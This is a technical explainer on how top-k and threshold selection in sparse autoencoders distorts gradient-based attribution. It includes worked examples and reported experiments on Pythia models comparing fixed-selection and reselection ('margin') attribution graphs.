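# Gradient-based attribution through top-k and other discrete selections

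## What selection does to a gradient

Gradient-based attribution methods use a neural network's derivatives to explain what it computes. The analyst picks one number that the network produces, such as the log-probability of a particular next word, and differentiates it with respect to the network's inputs or internal values. A value with a large derivative is treated as important. A single backward pass, the procedure used in training, gives the derivatives for every internal value at once, so the methods are practical even on models too large to test part by part.

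Many networks use top-k selection, which keeps the k largest numbers in a list and sets the rest to zero. In a mixture-of-experts model, it sends each token (a word or a piece of one) to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Sander, Puigcerver and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Differentiable and Sparse Top-k*, list beam search and the pruning of small weights among its other uses. Top-k selection is also used in sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for interpreting language models. In each case, the derivative describes how the output responds while the same items stay selected, so it doesn't show how close the next item came to being selected.

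### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model carries information from layer to layer as a vector of numbers, called an activation. Single coordinates of this vector are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to a mixture of unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis is that the model represents more concepts than it has coordinates by giving each concept a direction in the vector space. Interpretability researchers therefore look for directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, trained separately from the model, that learns a large dictionary of such directions, called features, and writes each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them.

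An SAE works in three steps. Its encoder gives every feature a score, which much of the literature calls a preactivation:

p = E(x − b_pre) + b_enc

Here x is the activation, each row of the matrix E belongs to one feature, and the two b vectors are learned biases. A selection rule then turns the scores p into coefficients z, most of which are zero. Last, the decoder rebuilds the activation from the coefficients:

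x̂ = Dz + b_pre

Each column of D is one feature's direction. Papers place the biases slightly differently, which changes nothing that follows.

The SAEs select a small number of features from a large dictionary. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports that the public SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small research model, select 16 of 32,768 features for each token.

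Three selection rules are in common use:

- ReLU keeps every positive score. zᵢ = pᵢ if pᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise.
- JumpReLU keeps every score above that feature's own learned threshold. zᵢ = pᵢ if pᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise, with θᵢ > 0.
- TopK keeps the k largest positive scores. zᵢ = pᵢ if pᵢ is positive and among the k largest, and 0 otherwise. The kth largest score is the cutoff.

ReLU is the oldest of these in SAE work and the easiest to differentiate, but it has drawbacks. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) points out that an encoder often assigns a low positive score to an absent feature, and ReLU lets all of these false positives through. Lowering the encoder's bias removes them but also shrinks the coefficient when the feature is present. A threshold separates the decision about whether a feature is present from the estimate of its strength. Training a ReLU autoencoder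 to be sparse also requires a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and Gao and colleagues object that this penalty pulls every positive coefficient towards zero. TopK needs no penalty because it sets the number of selected features directly. In their comparisons, it reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same sparsity.

An SAE may use a different selection rule at inference from the one in its name. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced a variant that keeps the n × k largest scores across a batch of n samples, so that one sample can use more features than another. To avoid making a feature's selection depend on the other samples in the batch at inference, the method switches to a JumpReLU rule with a single threshold, estimated from the smallest positive coefficients in several batches. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same arrangement. The switch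 matters for attribution because a threshold tests each feature independently, whereas under a true TopK rule a feature can enter only if another leaves or a place is empty.

### The derivative is a mask

All three rules have a common form. Each multiplies every score by 1 or by 0, so the coefficients are

zᵢ = mᵢ(p) · pᵢ

where mᵢ(p) is 1 if the rule selects feature i at the scores p, and 0 if not. The product rule gives the derivative of one coefficient with respect to any score:

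∂zᵢ/∂pⱼ = mᵢ · [i = j] + pᵢ · ∂mᵢ/∂pⱼ

The bracket equals 1 when i and j are the same feature and 0 otherwise. Only the second term captures how the selection responds to the scores. It is zero wherever no score lies exactly on a boundary, because the mask takes only the values 0 and 1 and therefore stays constant in a small region around any such point. The first term is 1 for a selected feature's own score and 0 for everything else, so the gradient passes unchanged through selected features and not at all through unselected ones.

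The rules differ at their boundaries. ReLU has a kink at zero, where the slope changes from 0 to 1 but the coefficient stays continuous. JumpReLU has a gap, since a coefficient that crosses its threshold jumps from 0 to θᵢ. TopK has two kinds of boundary, which Li separates in a proof. Where a score passes through zero, the coefficient enters or leaves at zero, so it doesn't jump. Where a selected and an unselected score tie, even a tiny change in the scores can make one coefficient jump from zero to the cutoff and the other drop from the cutoff to zero.

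*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami et al., 2025) describes the same facts geometrically. A TopK rule divides activation space into convex cells, one for each set of k features that can win, and within a cell the whole SAE is an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). For 16 features out of 32,768, there are up to about 10⁵⁹ such sets. The boundaries between cells have measure zero, so an activation drawn from real data practically never lands on one. The problem is therefore easy to overlook, because differentiation software returns a finite gradient at every activation it processes, and the jumps lie between those activations.

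### Two competing scores

Suppose there are two features with scores 2 and t, TopK keeps only the larger (k = 1), and the output is y = z₁ + 3z₂. At t = 1.9, TopK selects feature 1, so z = (2, 0) and y = 2. At t = 2.1, it selects feature 2, so z = (0, 2.1) and y = 6.3. Raising t by 0.2 therefore increases y by 4.3, even though the derivative of y with respect to t is 0 at t = 1.9.

Two more interventions on the same network show that the error takes other forms as well.

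| Scores before | Scores after | y before | y after | Change the gradient predicts | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.9 | 2, 2.1 | 2 | 6.3 | 0 | +4.3 |
| 2, 1.9 | 1.8, 1.9 | 2 | 5.7 | −0.2 | +3.7 |
| 2, 2.1 | 2, 1.9 | 6.3 | 2 | −0.6 | −4.3 |

In the middle row the gradient has the wrong sign. Weakening feature 1 raises y, because feature 2 is then selected instead and counts for three times as much. The derivative implies that y would fall, because feature 1 contributes positively to y.

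Under TopK, moving t from just below 2 to just above 2 changes y by about 4, however small the step. Under a ReLU rule, the same two features would both be present throughout, y would go from 7.7 to 8.3, and the derivative of 3 would predict that change exactly. Under a JumpReLU rule with thresholds of 1 and 2, y would also jump, from 2 to 8.3, but feature 1 would keep its coefficient, because of the three rules only TopK removes one feature when another enters.

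That displacement makes a zero gradient harder to interpret. Suppose the weight on feature 2 were 0 instead of 3, so that y = z₁. At t = 1.9, the derivative with respect to t would still be 0. Yet raising t to 2.1 would lower y from 2 to 0, because feature 2 would displace feature 1 and contribute nothing. The two networks have identical gradients at t = 1.9, but raising t to 2.1 increases y in the original network and decreases it in this one.

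### Interventions and their estimates

The direct way to learn what a component does is to intervene on it: set its value by hand, run the rest of the network, and record the change. Ablation sets the value to zero. Activation patching sets it to the value that it takes on a different input, for instance the same sentence with another name in it. If a is the original value, a + δ the new one and M the output of interest, the effect is

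Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, call activation patching the gold standard for locating causes inside a model. Its drawback is cost, as N components need N separate interventions for every prompt. Attribution patching estimates all N effects from one backward pass, by multiplying each gradient by the proposed change:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

This is a first-order approximation, and it can be poor even where the network has no discontinuities. In an early check, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with the results of real patching and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). On the line of best fit, the estimates were about twice the real effects. The error can also be concentrated, as in GPT-2, where *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of it to four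 components.

Zhang and Wang propose a correction for the smooth case. They expand the error into a curvature term, ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, and a smaller remainder. Computing the curvature term takes one extra backward pass. Adding it in several short steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. They also divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score, where a value near zero means the estimate is trustworthy.

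This diagnostic fails on the middle row of the table. The output is linear in the scores on either side of the tie, so every second derivative there is zero. The reliability score is therefore exactly zero, which would indicate a perfect estimate, although the estimate is −0.2 and the true effect is +3.7. Zhang and Wang's bounds don't cover this case because they assume that M is twice continuously differentiable along the path of the patch. The paper leaves the contribution of an SAE's ReLU or top-k encoder to future work, but describes it as an additional source of curvature. That seems the wrong term for a jump, which doesn't affect derivatives of any order at the starting point.

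Integrated gradients take derivatives at many points instead of one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline x′, such as a black image, and average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input x. The attribution to input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" motivates integrated gradients with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying its average, ½, by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in output.

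This agreement is an instance of completeness, the property that the attributions sum to the difference in output between input and baseline:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, as Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, so it depends on the theorem's conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues state in a footnote that F must be continuous everywhere. ReLU networks meet that condition, but networks with a TopK rule do not, and an average of slopes leaves out their jumps. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method is in a sense the only one with its properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, but completeness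 does not depend on those claims.

Even where completeness holds, it constrains only the sum of the attributions. Miglani and colleagues split the path for an image classifier, Inception-v3, at the point where the output had made 90% of its rise. The attributions from the nearly flat stretch after that point had on average about 2.5 times the norm of those from before it, but they largely cancelled when summed. They also did worse in tests that removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured the effect on the output.

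### Two causal questions

The numbers in the table differ because they measure different effects of the same change. Let Y(p, m) be the output when the scores are p and the mask is m, treating the mask as if an experimenter could set it separately. Let the scores change from p to p + Δp.

The fixed-selection effect is the change in output when the original features stay selected:

Y(p + Δp, m(p)) − Y(p, m(p))

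The total effect is the change when the rule is free to choose again:

Y(p + Δp, m(p + Δp)) − Y(p, m(p))

A gradient estimates the fixed-selection effect. The estimate is exact in the two-score example because the output is linear once the mask is fixed, but in a real network curvature adds error of the kind that Zhang and Wang correct. The difference between the fixed-selection effect and the effect when the selection is recomputed is the switch's contribution. For example, when t falls from 2.1 to 1.9, keeping feature 2 selected lowers y by 0.6, to 5.7. Recomputing the selection switches it back to feature 1 and lowers y by a further 3.7.

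When a change is too small to alter the selection, the two effects are equal and the gradient estimates both. How large a change can be before the effects differ depends on the features' margins, which are the distances their scores can move before the selection changes. The gradient doesn't measure these margins, so a reader who knows only the gradient cannot tell which effect an attribution score approximates for an intervention of a given size.

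Which effect to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how the selected features combine to produce an output has good reason to hold the selection fixed, and can measure that effect exactly by freezing the mask and running the network. Predicting what happens after an ablation requires the total effect. A claim that one feature causes another, or causes an output, is usually about what would happen under intervention, so a zero fixed-selection effect does not refute it.

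The effect of a changed selection also depends on whether the model itself makes that selection. A mixture-of-experts router is part of the model, so choosing different experts changes the computation and possibly the answer. An SAE only describes the model's activation. If a small change in that activation swaps one feature for another, the description changes abruptly while the model's computation barely changes, unless the researcher writes the SAE's reconstruction back into the model and continues running it from there.

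An analyst can hold a hard selection fixed and interpret the gradient as conditional on it. Alternatively, the analyst can use reselection, predicting how all the scores move, including those of unselected features, and then applying the rule again. A third option is a straight-through estimator, which keeps the hard rule in the forward pass but uses a substitute derivative in the backward pass. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train JumpReLU thresholds this way because the true gradient of their loss with respect to the threshold is zero almost everywhere. The analyst can also replace the rule with a relaxation, a smooth function that approximates it, as Sander and colleagues do for top-k. Substitute derivatives and relaxations can both produce nonzero gradients for items that the hard rule leaves out, but only an intervention can show whether those gradients match the effect of switching the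 item on.

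## Removing a feature upstream of a TopK sparse autoencoder

The two-score network is invented, so it doesn't show how often an intervention changes the selection in a real SAE. Li measured this in Pythia models, using SAEs at two consecutive layers. Li removed one feature at the earlier layer, recorded which features the later SAE then selected, and compared the result with two predictions made from derivatives.

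### The experiment

Each test uses an upstream SAE and a downstream SAE one layer apart. Five of the public pairs use TopK: three on Pythia-70M, one on a version of that model trained on deduplicated text, and one on the larger Pythia-160M. A sixth public pair uses ReLU. Li also trained eight new TopK pairs on Pythia-70M, whose SAEs each select 32 of 16,384 features. Most of the detailed results are for the public pair at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, whose SAEs each select 16 of 32,768 features. This pair is called the main pair below.

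Li drew one token position from each of 512 passages in the validation file of the Pile, a large public text collection. At each position, Li multiplied the coefficient of every selected upstream feature, one at a time, by 0, 0.5 and 0.9. A factor of 0 removes the feature, so the main pair gives 16 × 512 = 8,192 removals.

If feature i has coefficient uᵢ and direction dᵢ, multiplying its coefficient by α adds

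v = (α − 1) · uᵢ · dᵢ

to the model's activation x. Everything else in x stays as it was, including whatever the upstream SAE failed to reconstruct. The model's next block, f, turns x + v into a new downstream activation. The downstream encoder computes new scores from that activation, and TopK turns them into new coefficients. These are the exact coefficients after the intervention, and both predictions are judged by how close they come to them. The block acts on one position while the others stay fixed, so the experiment leaves out effects that reach later words through attention.

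### Two predictions from the same derivatives

An attribution graph estimates the new coefficients from derivatives taken before the intervention. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the block's output with respect to its input, evaluated at x. The columns of D are the upstream features' directions, and the rows of E are the downstream encoder's. The graph is the matrix

W = EJD

Column i of D is the direction of upstream feature i. Multiplying it by J gives the first-order effect on the downstream activation of moving along that direction, and multiplying by E converts this into an effect on every downstream score. The entry Wⱼᵢ is therefore the derivative of downstream score j with respect to upstream coefficient i. For an intervention on feature i, the predicted change in the downstream scores is

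Δp̂ = (α − 1) · uᵢ · (column i of W)

Li converts the predicted scores to coefficients in two ways. The standard graph uses fixed selection, adding the predicted changes to the features that were already selected:

ẑ_standard = z + P Δp̂

Here z is the vector of original coefficients, and P is the mask that keeps the originally selected features and sets the rest to zero. The margin graph uses reselection, adding the predicted changes to all the scores and applying the rule again:

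ẑ_margin = TopK(p + Δp̂)

Researchers usually hold the selection fixed, partly because this leaves much less to compute. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the input and output of a model's feedforward layer, with a penalty that makes the matrix of derivatives between them sparse. With about 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the full matrices would have around a trillion entries. They keep only the k × k entries between selected features, which makes the matrices about a million times smaller. They drop the unselected inputs, arguing that switching one on would give more than k features, which a TopK SAE cannot produce. This holds if only one coefficient changes. But when the scores change, a new feature can replace a selected one, and the k × k matrix has no row for the new feature.

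### The margin

A feature's margin is the distance its own score must move, with all other scores held still, before the selection changes. Write cₖ for the cutoff and cₖ₊₁ for the next largest score. The margin of feature j is

μⱼ = pⱼ − max(cₖ₊₁, 0) if feature j is selected

μⱼ = pⱼ − max(cₖ, 0) if it is not

A selected feature leaves the selection only if its score falls below the highest unselected score or below zero, and an unselected feature enters only if its score rises above both the lowest selected score and zero. Without ties, the margin is positive for selected features and negative for the rest.

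In this example, an SAE has four features and k = 2. The features' scores are 5, 3, 2.9 and 1, and an upstream intervention changes them by 0, −0.3, +0.1 and 0. We assume the predicted score changes are exact.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 5 | 3 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Margin before | 2.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −2 |
| Coefficient before | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
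| Change in score | 0 | −0.3 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Score after | 5 | 2.7 | 3 | 1 |
| Coefficient after, standard graph | 5 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Coefficient after, margin graph and exact | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Feature 2 falls by more than its margin and leaves, and feature 3 takes its place. Li measures a prediction's relative error by dividing the length of its error vector by the length of the exact change in coefficients:

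‖Δẑ − Δz‖ / ‖Δz‖

The exact change is (0, −3, +3, 0), with length √18 ≈ 4.24. The standard graph predicts (0, −0.3, 0, 0). The difference between the two has length √16.29 ≈ 4.04, so the relative error is about 0.95, compared with 1 for predicting no change. The scores moved by at most 0.3, but two coefficients moved by 3, because the height of each jump depends on the cutoff.

### How often the selection changes

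Removing one feature changed the downstream selection in 74% to 89% of cases on the five public TopK pairs. The share was 84% on the main pair and 92% on the newly trained ones. Li had decided in advance that a share below 10% would count against the idea that selection changes matter. On the public pairs, halving a coefficient changed the selection in 56% to 71% of cases, and reducing it by a tenth did so in 19% to 25%.

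Selections change so easily because some unselected features score only slightly lower than the selected ones. On the public TopK pairs, the nearest unselected feature typically had a margin between −0.018 and −0.008, in the units of the model's activation. The cutoff was only 6% to 15% of the largest score, so the features near it were weak. When an intervention on the main pair changed the selection, it replaced about two of the 16 features on average.

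When a removal changed the selection on the public TopK pairs, the few features that entered or left accounted on average for 73% to 84% of the squared length of the change in the coefficients. Entering features alone accounted for 33% to 39%. The coefficient of a typical entering or leaving feature moved 5.7 to 10.1 times as far as its score.

On the ReLU pair, removing a feature also moved some downstream score across zero in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change. A ReLU coefficient is zero at the point where its feature turns on or off, so crossing that point adds little error. The large errors under TopK therefore require both frequent switching and a jump in the coefficient at the switch.

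### How accurate the two graphs are

The table gives each graph's median relative error when the upstream coefficient is multiplied by 0, 0.5 or 0.9.

| Pair | Standard, 0 | Margin, 0 | Standard, 0.5 | Margin, 0.5 | Standard, 0.9 | Margin, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 (main pair) | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.702 | 0.042 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 0.803 | 0.073 | 0.612 | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
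| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | 0.784 | 0.106 | 0.780 | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.759 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Pythia-70M deduplicated, layers 3 and 4 | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.781 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| The same model and layers, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Newly trained pairs, average of eight | 0.842 | 0.050 | 0.866 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

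When a feature is removed on the main pair, reselection reduces the error from 0.739 to 0.121. Halving the feature's coefficient instead of removing it hardly lowers the standard graph's error, and slightly raises it on the newly trained pairs. Jumps would produce this pattern, since a smaller intervention shrinks the ordinary changes but leaves the jumps about as high.

At a factor of 0.9, most interventions don't change which features are selected, so the low median errors describe cases where treating the selection as fixed was correct. They don't measure the error in the minority of cases where a feature did switch.

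The ReLU pair's errors, 0.075 and 0.022, are far below those of the TopK pair on the same model and layers. Besides the rule, the two releases differ in training software, amount of data and context length. The upstream ReLU SAE also selects about 87 features at a typical position, compared with 16 for the TopK one, so removing one feature is probably a smaller intervention, which could explain some of the gap in error. The smaller intervention doesn't explain why the crossing features carry only 5% of the change, because jumps would make up a larger share of a small change than of a large one.

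Unlike the standard graph, the margin graph keeps the predicted changes for all 32,768 downstream features and computes a new cutoff. To separate the effects of these two changes, Li tested a control that keeps every feature but compares its predicted score with the old cutoff. With the three factors pooled, the error on the main pair was 0.564 for the standard graph, 0.516 for the control, and 0.033 for the margin graph. Keeping the unselected features therefore reduces the error only slightly unless the cutoff is also updated.

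A variation on the four-score example shows why. Suppose feature 2 falls to 2.7 as before, but feature 3 stays at 2.9. Feature 3 now has the second-largest score, so TopK selects it and gives it a coefficient of 2.9. The control, however, would drop feature 2 without replacing it, because both features are below the old cutoff of 3.

Li also checked whether the margin graph correctly predicts which features enter the selection. On the public TopK pairs, 80% to 90% of the features it predicted would enter did so, and it found 82% to 92% of those that entered. Neither the margin nor the predicted change is enough by itself. Given the number of features that would enter on the main pair, about 85% of those picked by predicted score were correct, compared with about 43% of those picked for being nearest the cutoff and about 2.6% of those picked for having the largest predicted increase. Most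 of the 32,768 features are so far below the cutoff that even a large increase leaves them unselected, so looking for newly selected features by following the strongest edges in W would nearly always pick the wrong ones.

### When reselection is exact

Li proves that the margin graph makes no error if the block is affine along the intervention, meaning that

f(x + tv) = f(x) + tJv for every t from 0 to 1

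The encoder's scores are an affine function of the downstream activation, so if the block is also affine, the predicted scores equal the true scores. Applying the same rule to both then gives the same coefficients. The proof holds for interventions of any size and for any number of features that switch.

The standard graph can still be badly wrong in this ideal case because it predicts no change for any entering feature. If those features account for a fraction s of the squared change, the graph's relative error is at least √s, and improving the derivatives cannot lower that minimum. In the four-score example, s is 9/18, so the minimum is 0.71, and the actual error is 0.95. For an intervention with an entering share of 0.33, the average on the main pair, the minimum on an affine block is 0.57.

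Real blocks are curved, because attention weights and feedforward layers respond nonlinearly to their input. All of the margin graph's error comes from this curvature. To bound it, suppose that the derivative matrix changes along the path at a limited rate:

‖J(x + tv) − J(x)‖ ≤ L · t · ‖v‖

Integrating the difference from t = 0 to t = 1 shows that the error in score j is at most

εⱼ = ½ · ‖eⱼ‖ · L · ‖v‖²

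where eⱼ is the feature's encoder row. A score error alters the selection only if it carries a feature across the cutoff. The prediction for feature j is therefore safe if the size of its predicted margin exceeds εⱼ plus the largest ε among the features on the other side. Both errors count, because one score may be too high while the other is too low. In the example, features 2 and 3 have predicted scores of 2.7 and 3. If each can be wrong by at most 0.1, their order is certain. If each can be wrong by 0.2, it isn't.

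Li uses the term "error band" for the range of margins where this test is inconclusive. For a given L, doubling the length of the intervention makes the band four times as wide. Because the true value of L is unknown in practice, Li estimated it from the derivatives at three points on the path. This estimate may miss a sharper change between those points, so the result is an empirical check, not a guarantee.

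The check also rejected interventions above a size fixed on separate data. Pooled over the three factors, it accepted 59% to 87% of the predicted states (selected or unselected) on the public and new TopK pairs, and none of the roughly 668 million accepted predictions was wrong. However, almost all of these predictions concerned unselected features, few of which were ever likely to become selected. For complete removals, the check accepted only about 6% to 29% of the features predicted to be selected, which are the ones that appear in an explanation.

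### Better scores and larger interventions

Integrated gradients miss the jumps caused by TopK selection when TopK is part of the function they differentiate. Li avoids this by leaving TopK out and averaging the derivatives of the scores, which change continuously with the intervention. Completeness then holds for each score, so averaging over the whole path gives the exact change in that score, and averaging over a finite number of points gives a very close approximation. Li then applies TopK to the resulting scores, which restores the jumps.

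On the main pair, evaluating the derivative at five points along the path reduced the median error, pooled over the three scaling factors, to 0.000028, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph. This takes five derivative evaluations for every intervention, whereas the margin graph needs one for each upstream feature, and that one can be reused for every scaling factor and combination of features.

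Improving the scores without reselecting barely reduces the error. Li tested a published correction that recomputes the attention weights exactly and approximates the rest of the block to first order. With the original selection, the correction reduced the main pair's pooled error only from 0.564 to 0.552. With reselection, the error was 0.024.

The curvature matters more when several features are removed together. The margin graph predicts the joint effect of removing them by adding its separate predictions for each feature, and the next table shows the median errors.

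| Features removed | New pairs, standard | New pairs, margin | Main pair, standard | Main pair, margin | Main pair, integrated gradients with reselection (5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.770 | 0.287 | 0.685 | 0.347 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 0.676 | 0.371 | 0.613 | 0.425 | 0.0011 |
| 8 | 0.590 | 0.405 | 0.578 | 0.498 | 0.0034 |
| 16 | 0.551 | 0.458 | 0.631 | 0.670 | 0.1237 |

The margin graph's advantage shrinks quickly as more features are removed. On the newly trained pairs, its error rises from 0.050 for one feature to 0.287 for two. On the main pair, it does worse than the standard graph when 16 features are removed, which is every feature the upstream SAE selected at each position.

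Removing more features makes v longer, and the bound on the score errors grows with the square of that length. On one of the new pairs, the share of selection states outside the error band fell from 23% with two features removed to about one in 17 million with 16. When the predicted scores are poor, reselection can also make the prediction worse, because letting in the wrong feature adds an error about as large as the cutoff. The standard graph avoids this error because it never predicts a jump.

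The standard graph's error falls as more features are removed from the new pairs. This is probably because the ordinary score changes keep growing while each jump stays near the height of the cutoff, so the jumps make up less of the total. Integrated gradients with reselection remain much more accurate than either graph. Even when all 16 features are removed on the main pair, using ten points instead of five reduces their error from 0.124 to 0.019.

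### The cost of predicting

The margin graph was slower than intervention at the number of interventions in this experiment, although attribution methods are usually used because they are faster. On an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, Li measured 10.3 milliseconds to build the graph and predict the results of a position's 48 interventions on the main pair. Running the block again for all 48 took 2.9 milliseconds and gave exact results. The graph was still slower at 768 interventions, the largest number timed, taking 12.4 milliseconds against 6.5. On an Apple M4 processor, it became faster at 192 interventions, taking 41 milliseconds against 58.

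Recomputation takes little compute here because it runs only one block at one position and reuses stored results for earlier positions. The timings therefore don't establish how the methods would compare on larger models or on paths across many layers. On the A100, integrated gradients with five points took 10.7 milliseconds for the same 48 interventions, barely longer than the margin graph, so the less accurate method saved almost no time.

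Li therefore recommends recomputation for anyone who needs only the new coefficients. A graph can also show how each upstream feature changes each downstream score. The results support keeping the rows for unselected features for this use, because fixed selection discards the rows needed to identify which features were close to entering the top k.

### Displacement without a connection

Under TopK, an intervention can change a feature's coefficient without changing its score. If an intervention raises feature 3's score by 0.2 and changes no others, the original scores of 5, 3, 2.9 and 1 become 5, 3, 3.1 and 1, and the coefficients go from (5, 3, 0, 0) to (5, 0, 3.1, 0). Feature 2's coefficient drops to zero, although its score is still 3 and its entry in W for this intervention is zero.

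There is no weight between features 2 and 3 either. The encoder computes each score separately from the activation, so one feature's score is not an input to another's. The features compete only because TopK keeps a limited number of them. For an affine block, Li proves that a selected feature whose own score falls by less than its margin can drop out only if a competing feature's score rises enough to make up the difference. A feature can also enter without its own score changing, as feature 3 did at 2.9 because feature 2's score had fallen.

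This cannot happen with a fixed threshold. If all four features have a JumpReLU threshold of 2.95, the coefficients before the intervention are again (5, 3, 0, 0). After feature 3's score rises to 3.1, they are (5, 3, 3.1, 0). Feature 3 still jumps, but feature 2 is unaffected because each coefficient depends only on that feature's own score.

Under both rules, a zero entry in W means that the upstream feature has no first-order effect on the downstream score. With a threshold and an affine block, this implies that the upstream feature has no effect on the coefficient. Under TopK, it may still have an effect. In the example, the upstream feature causes feature 2 to disappear, by the usual test of intervention.

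That causal claim is true of the SAE's coefficients, but it depends on the other features present and on the choice of k. If feature 3 had started at 2, raising it by 0.2 would not have affected feature 2. With k = 3, both features would have been selected before and after the change. Since the trainer of the SAE chooses k, a displacement by itself is weak evidence that one concept suppresses another inside the language model. Separate tests are needed to determine whether such a link also appears in the model's output or in an SAE from another training run.

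### SAEs that use thresholds

Li extends the definitions to JumpReLU, where a feature's margin is its score minus its threshold and reselection keeps every feature whose predicted score is above its threshold. A BatchTopK SAE with a fixed threshold at inference fits the same definition. Li mentions both types but measured only TopK pairs and the one ReLU pair.

This is a considerable gap because *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state-of-the-art architectures. Its BatchTopK SAEs switch to a single threshold after training, so in use a latent's activation still jumps at the threshold, but whether the latent is active no longer depends on the other latents' values.

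Some of Li's findings should carry over to SAEs that select features by fixed thresholds. A feature's activation still jumps when the feature crosses its threshold, so a graph with fixed selection would give that feature the wrong coefficient. Comparing predicted scores with the old cutoff failed under TopK but would be correct here, because the threshold doesn't move. The number of selected features can also change. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* reports that its SAEs selected a single feature on some inputs and more than 80 on others.

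The size of the error is harder to predict because it depends on how many scores lie near their thresholds and how far an intervention moves them, and training with a different rule may change both. The TopK figure of 74% to 89% therefore doesn't estimate the error for threshold SAEs, and the ReLU pair is a poor substitute because its coefficients don't jump.

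## Whether the links hold for the model's output and across training runs

The margin graph predicts the downstream SAE's coefficients much better than the standard graph does. Researchers usually want those coefficients in order to explain what the model does, so Li also tested whether the more accurate coefficients give more accurate predictions of the model's output. On the one task tested, their predictions were less accurate than those from the standard graph's coefficients.

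### Writing the coefficients back into the model

The task on the main pair is subject-verb agreement. Each prompt has a subject noun, a preposition and a second noun, and stops before the verb. One noun is singular and the other is plural. After "The author near the cabinets", for example, the model should prefer "is" to "are". Li measures this preference by the logit difference, which is the correct verb form's logit minus the incorrect form's. A logit is the number from which the model computes a word's probability.

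Li also prepared an induction task, in which the model must repeat a continuation from earlier in the prompt. A task qualified only if the model preferred the right answer on at least 70% of a separate set of prompts. Pythia-70M scored 93% on agreement and 44% on induction, so only the agreement task qualified.

At the last word of each of 200 test prompts, Li multiplied each of the 16 selected upstream features by 0, 0.5 and 0.9, making 9,600 interventions. Running the model on from each one gives the true change in the logit difference. To find the change that a graph predicts, Li replaces the downstream activation y with

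y + G(ẑ − z)

and runs the model on from there. Here z holds the original coefficients, ẑ the graph's predicted ones, and G is the downstream decoder. The error is the absolute gap between the two changes. Li dropped interventions with a true effect under 0.034, the median size on the separate prompts, and kept 4,893. The table gives the mean errors on these.

| Coefficients written into the model | All factors | Factor 0 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.9 |
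|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.054 |
| Standard graph plus random features | 0.185 | 0.240 | 0.147 | 0.083 |
| Original coefficients (no change) | 0.237 | 0.308 | 0.190 | 0.103 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 | 0.350 | 0.239 | 0.163 |

The margin graph's error is almost twice the standard graph's and larger than the error from predicting no change. The margin graph was more accurate than the standard graph on only 22% of the interventions. When the small interventions are added back, the order stays the same, with errors of 0.178 for the margin graph, 0.084 for the standard graph and 0.127 for predicting no change.

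The second row is a control that uses the standard graph's coefficients and adds as many unselected features as the margin graph does, but chooses them at random and sets each to the margin graph's new cutoff. When the margin graph's own added features were used instead, the error rose to 0.247, so the features that were close to being selected increased the error more than random ones did.

Wrong guesses about which features enter can't explain much of this error, because the mean error was still 0.269 when Li substituted the exact coefficients, computed by running the block after the intervention. A perfect prediction of the coefficients would therefore have done worse on this test than no prediction.

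Li added the test after the main results but fixed its criteria before seeing the outcome. It covers one templated task, one SAE pair and one model of about 70 million parameters, with interventions only at the last word. As a counterexample, it refutes the general claim that better coefficients must predict the output better, but it doesn't establish that the standard graph would do better on other tasks, in larger models or with SAEs that reconstruct activations more closely. The explanation for the result has broader support, because Li measured the geometry behind it on every pair of SAEs.

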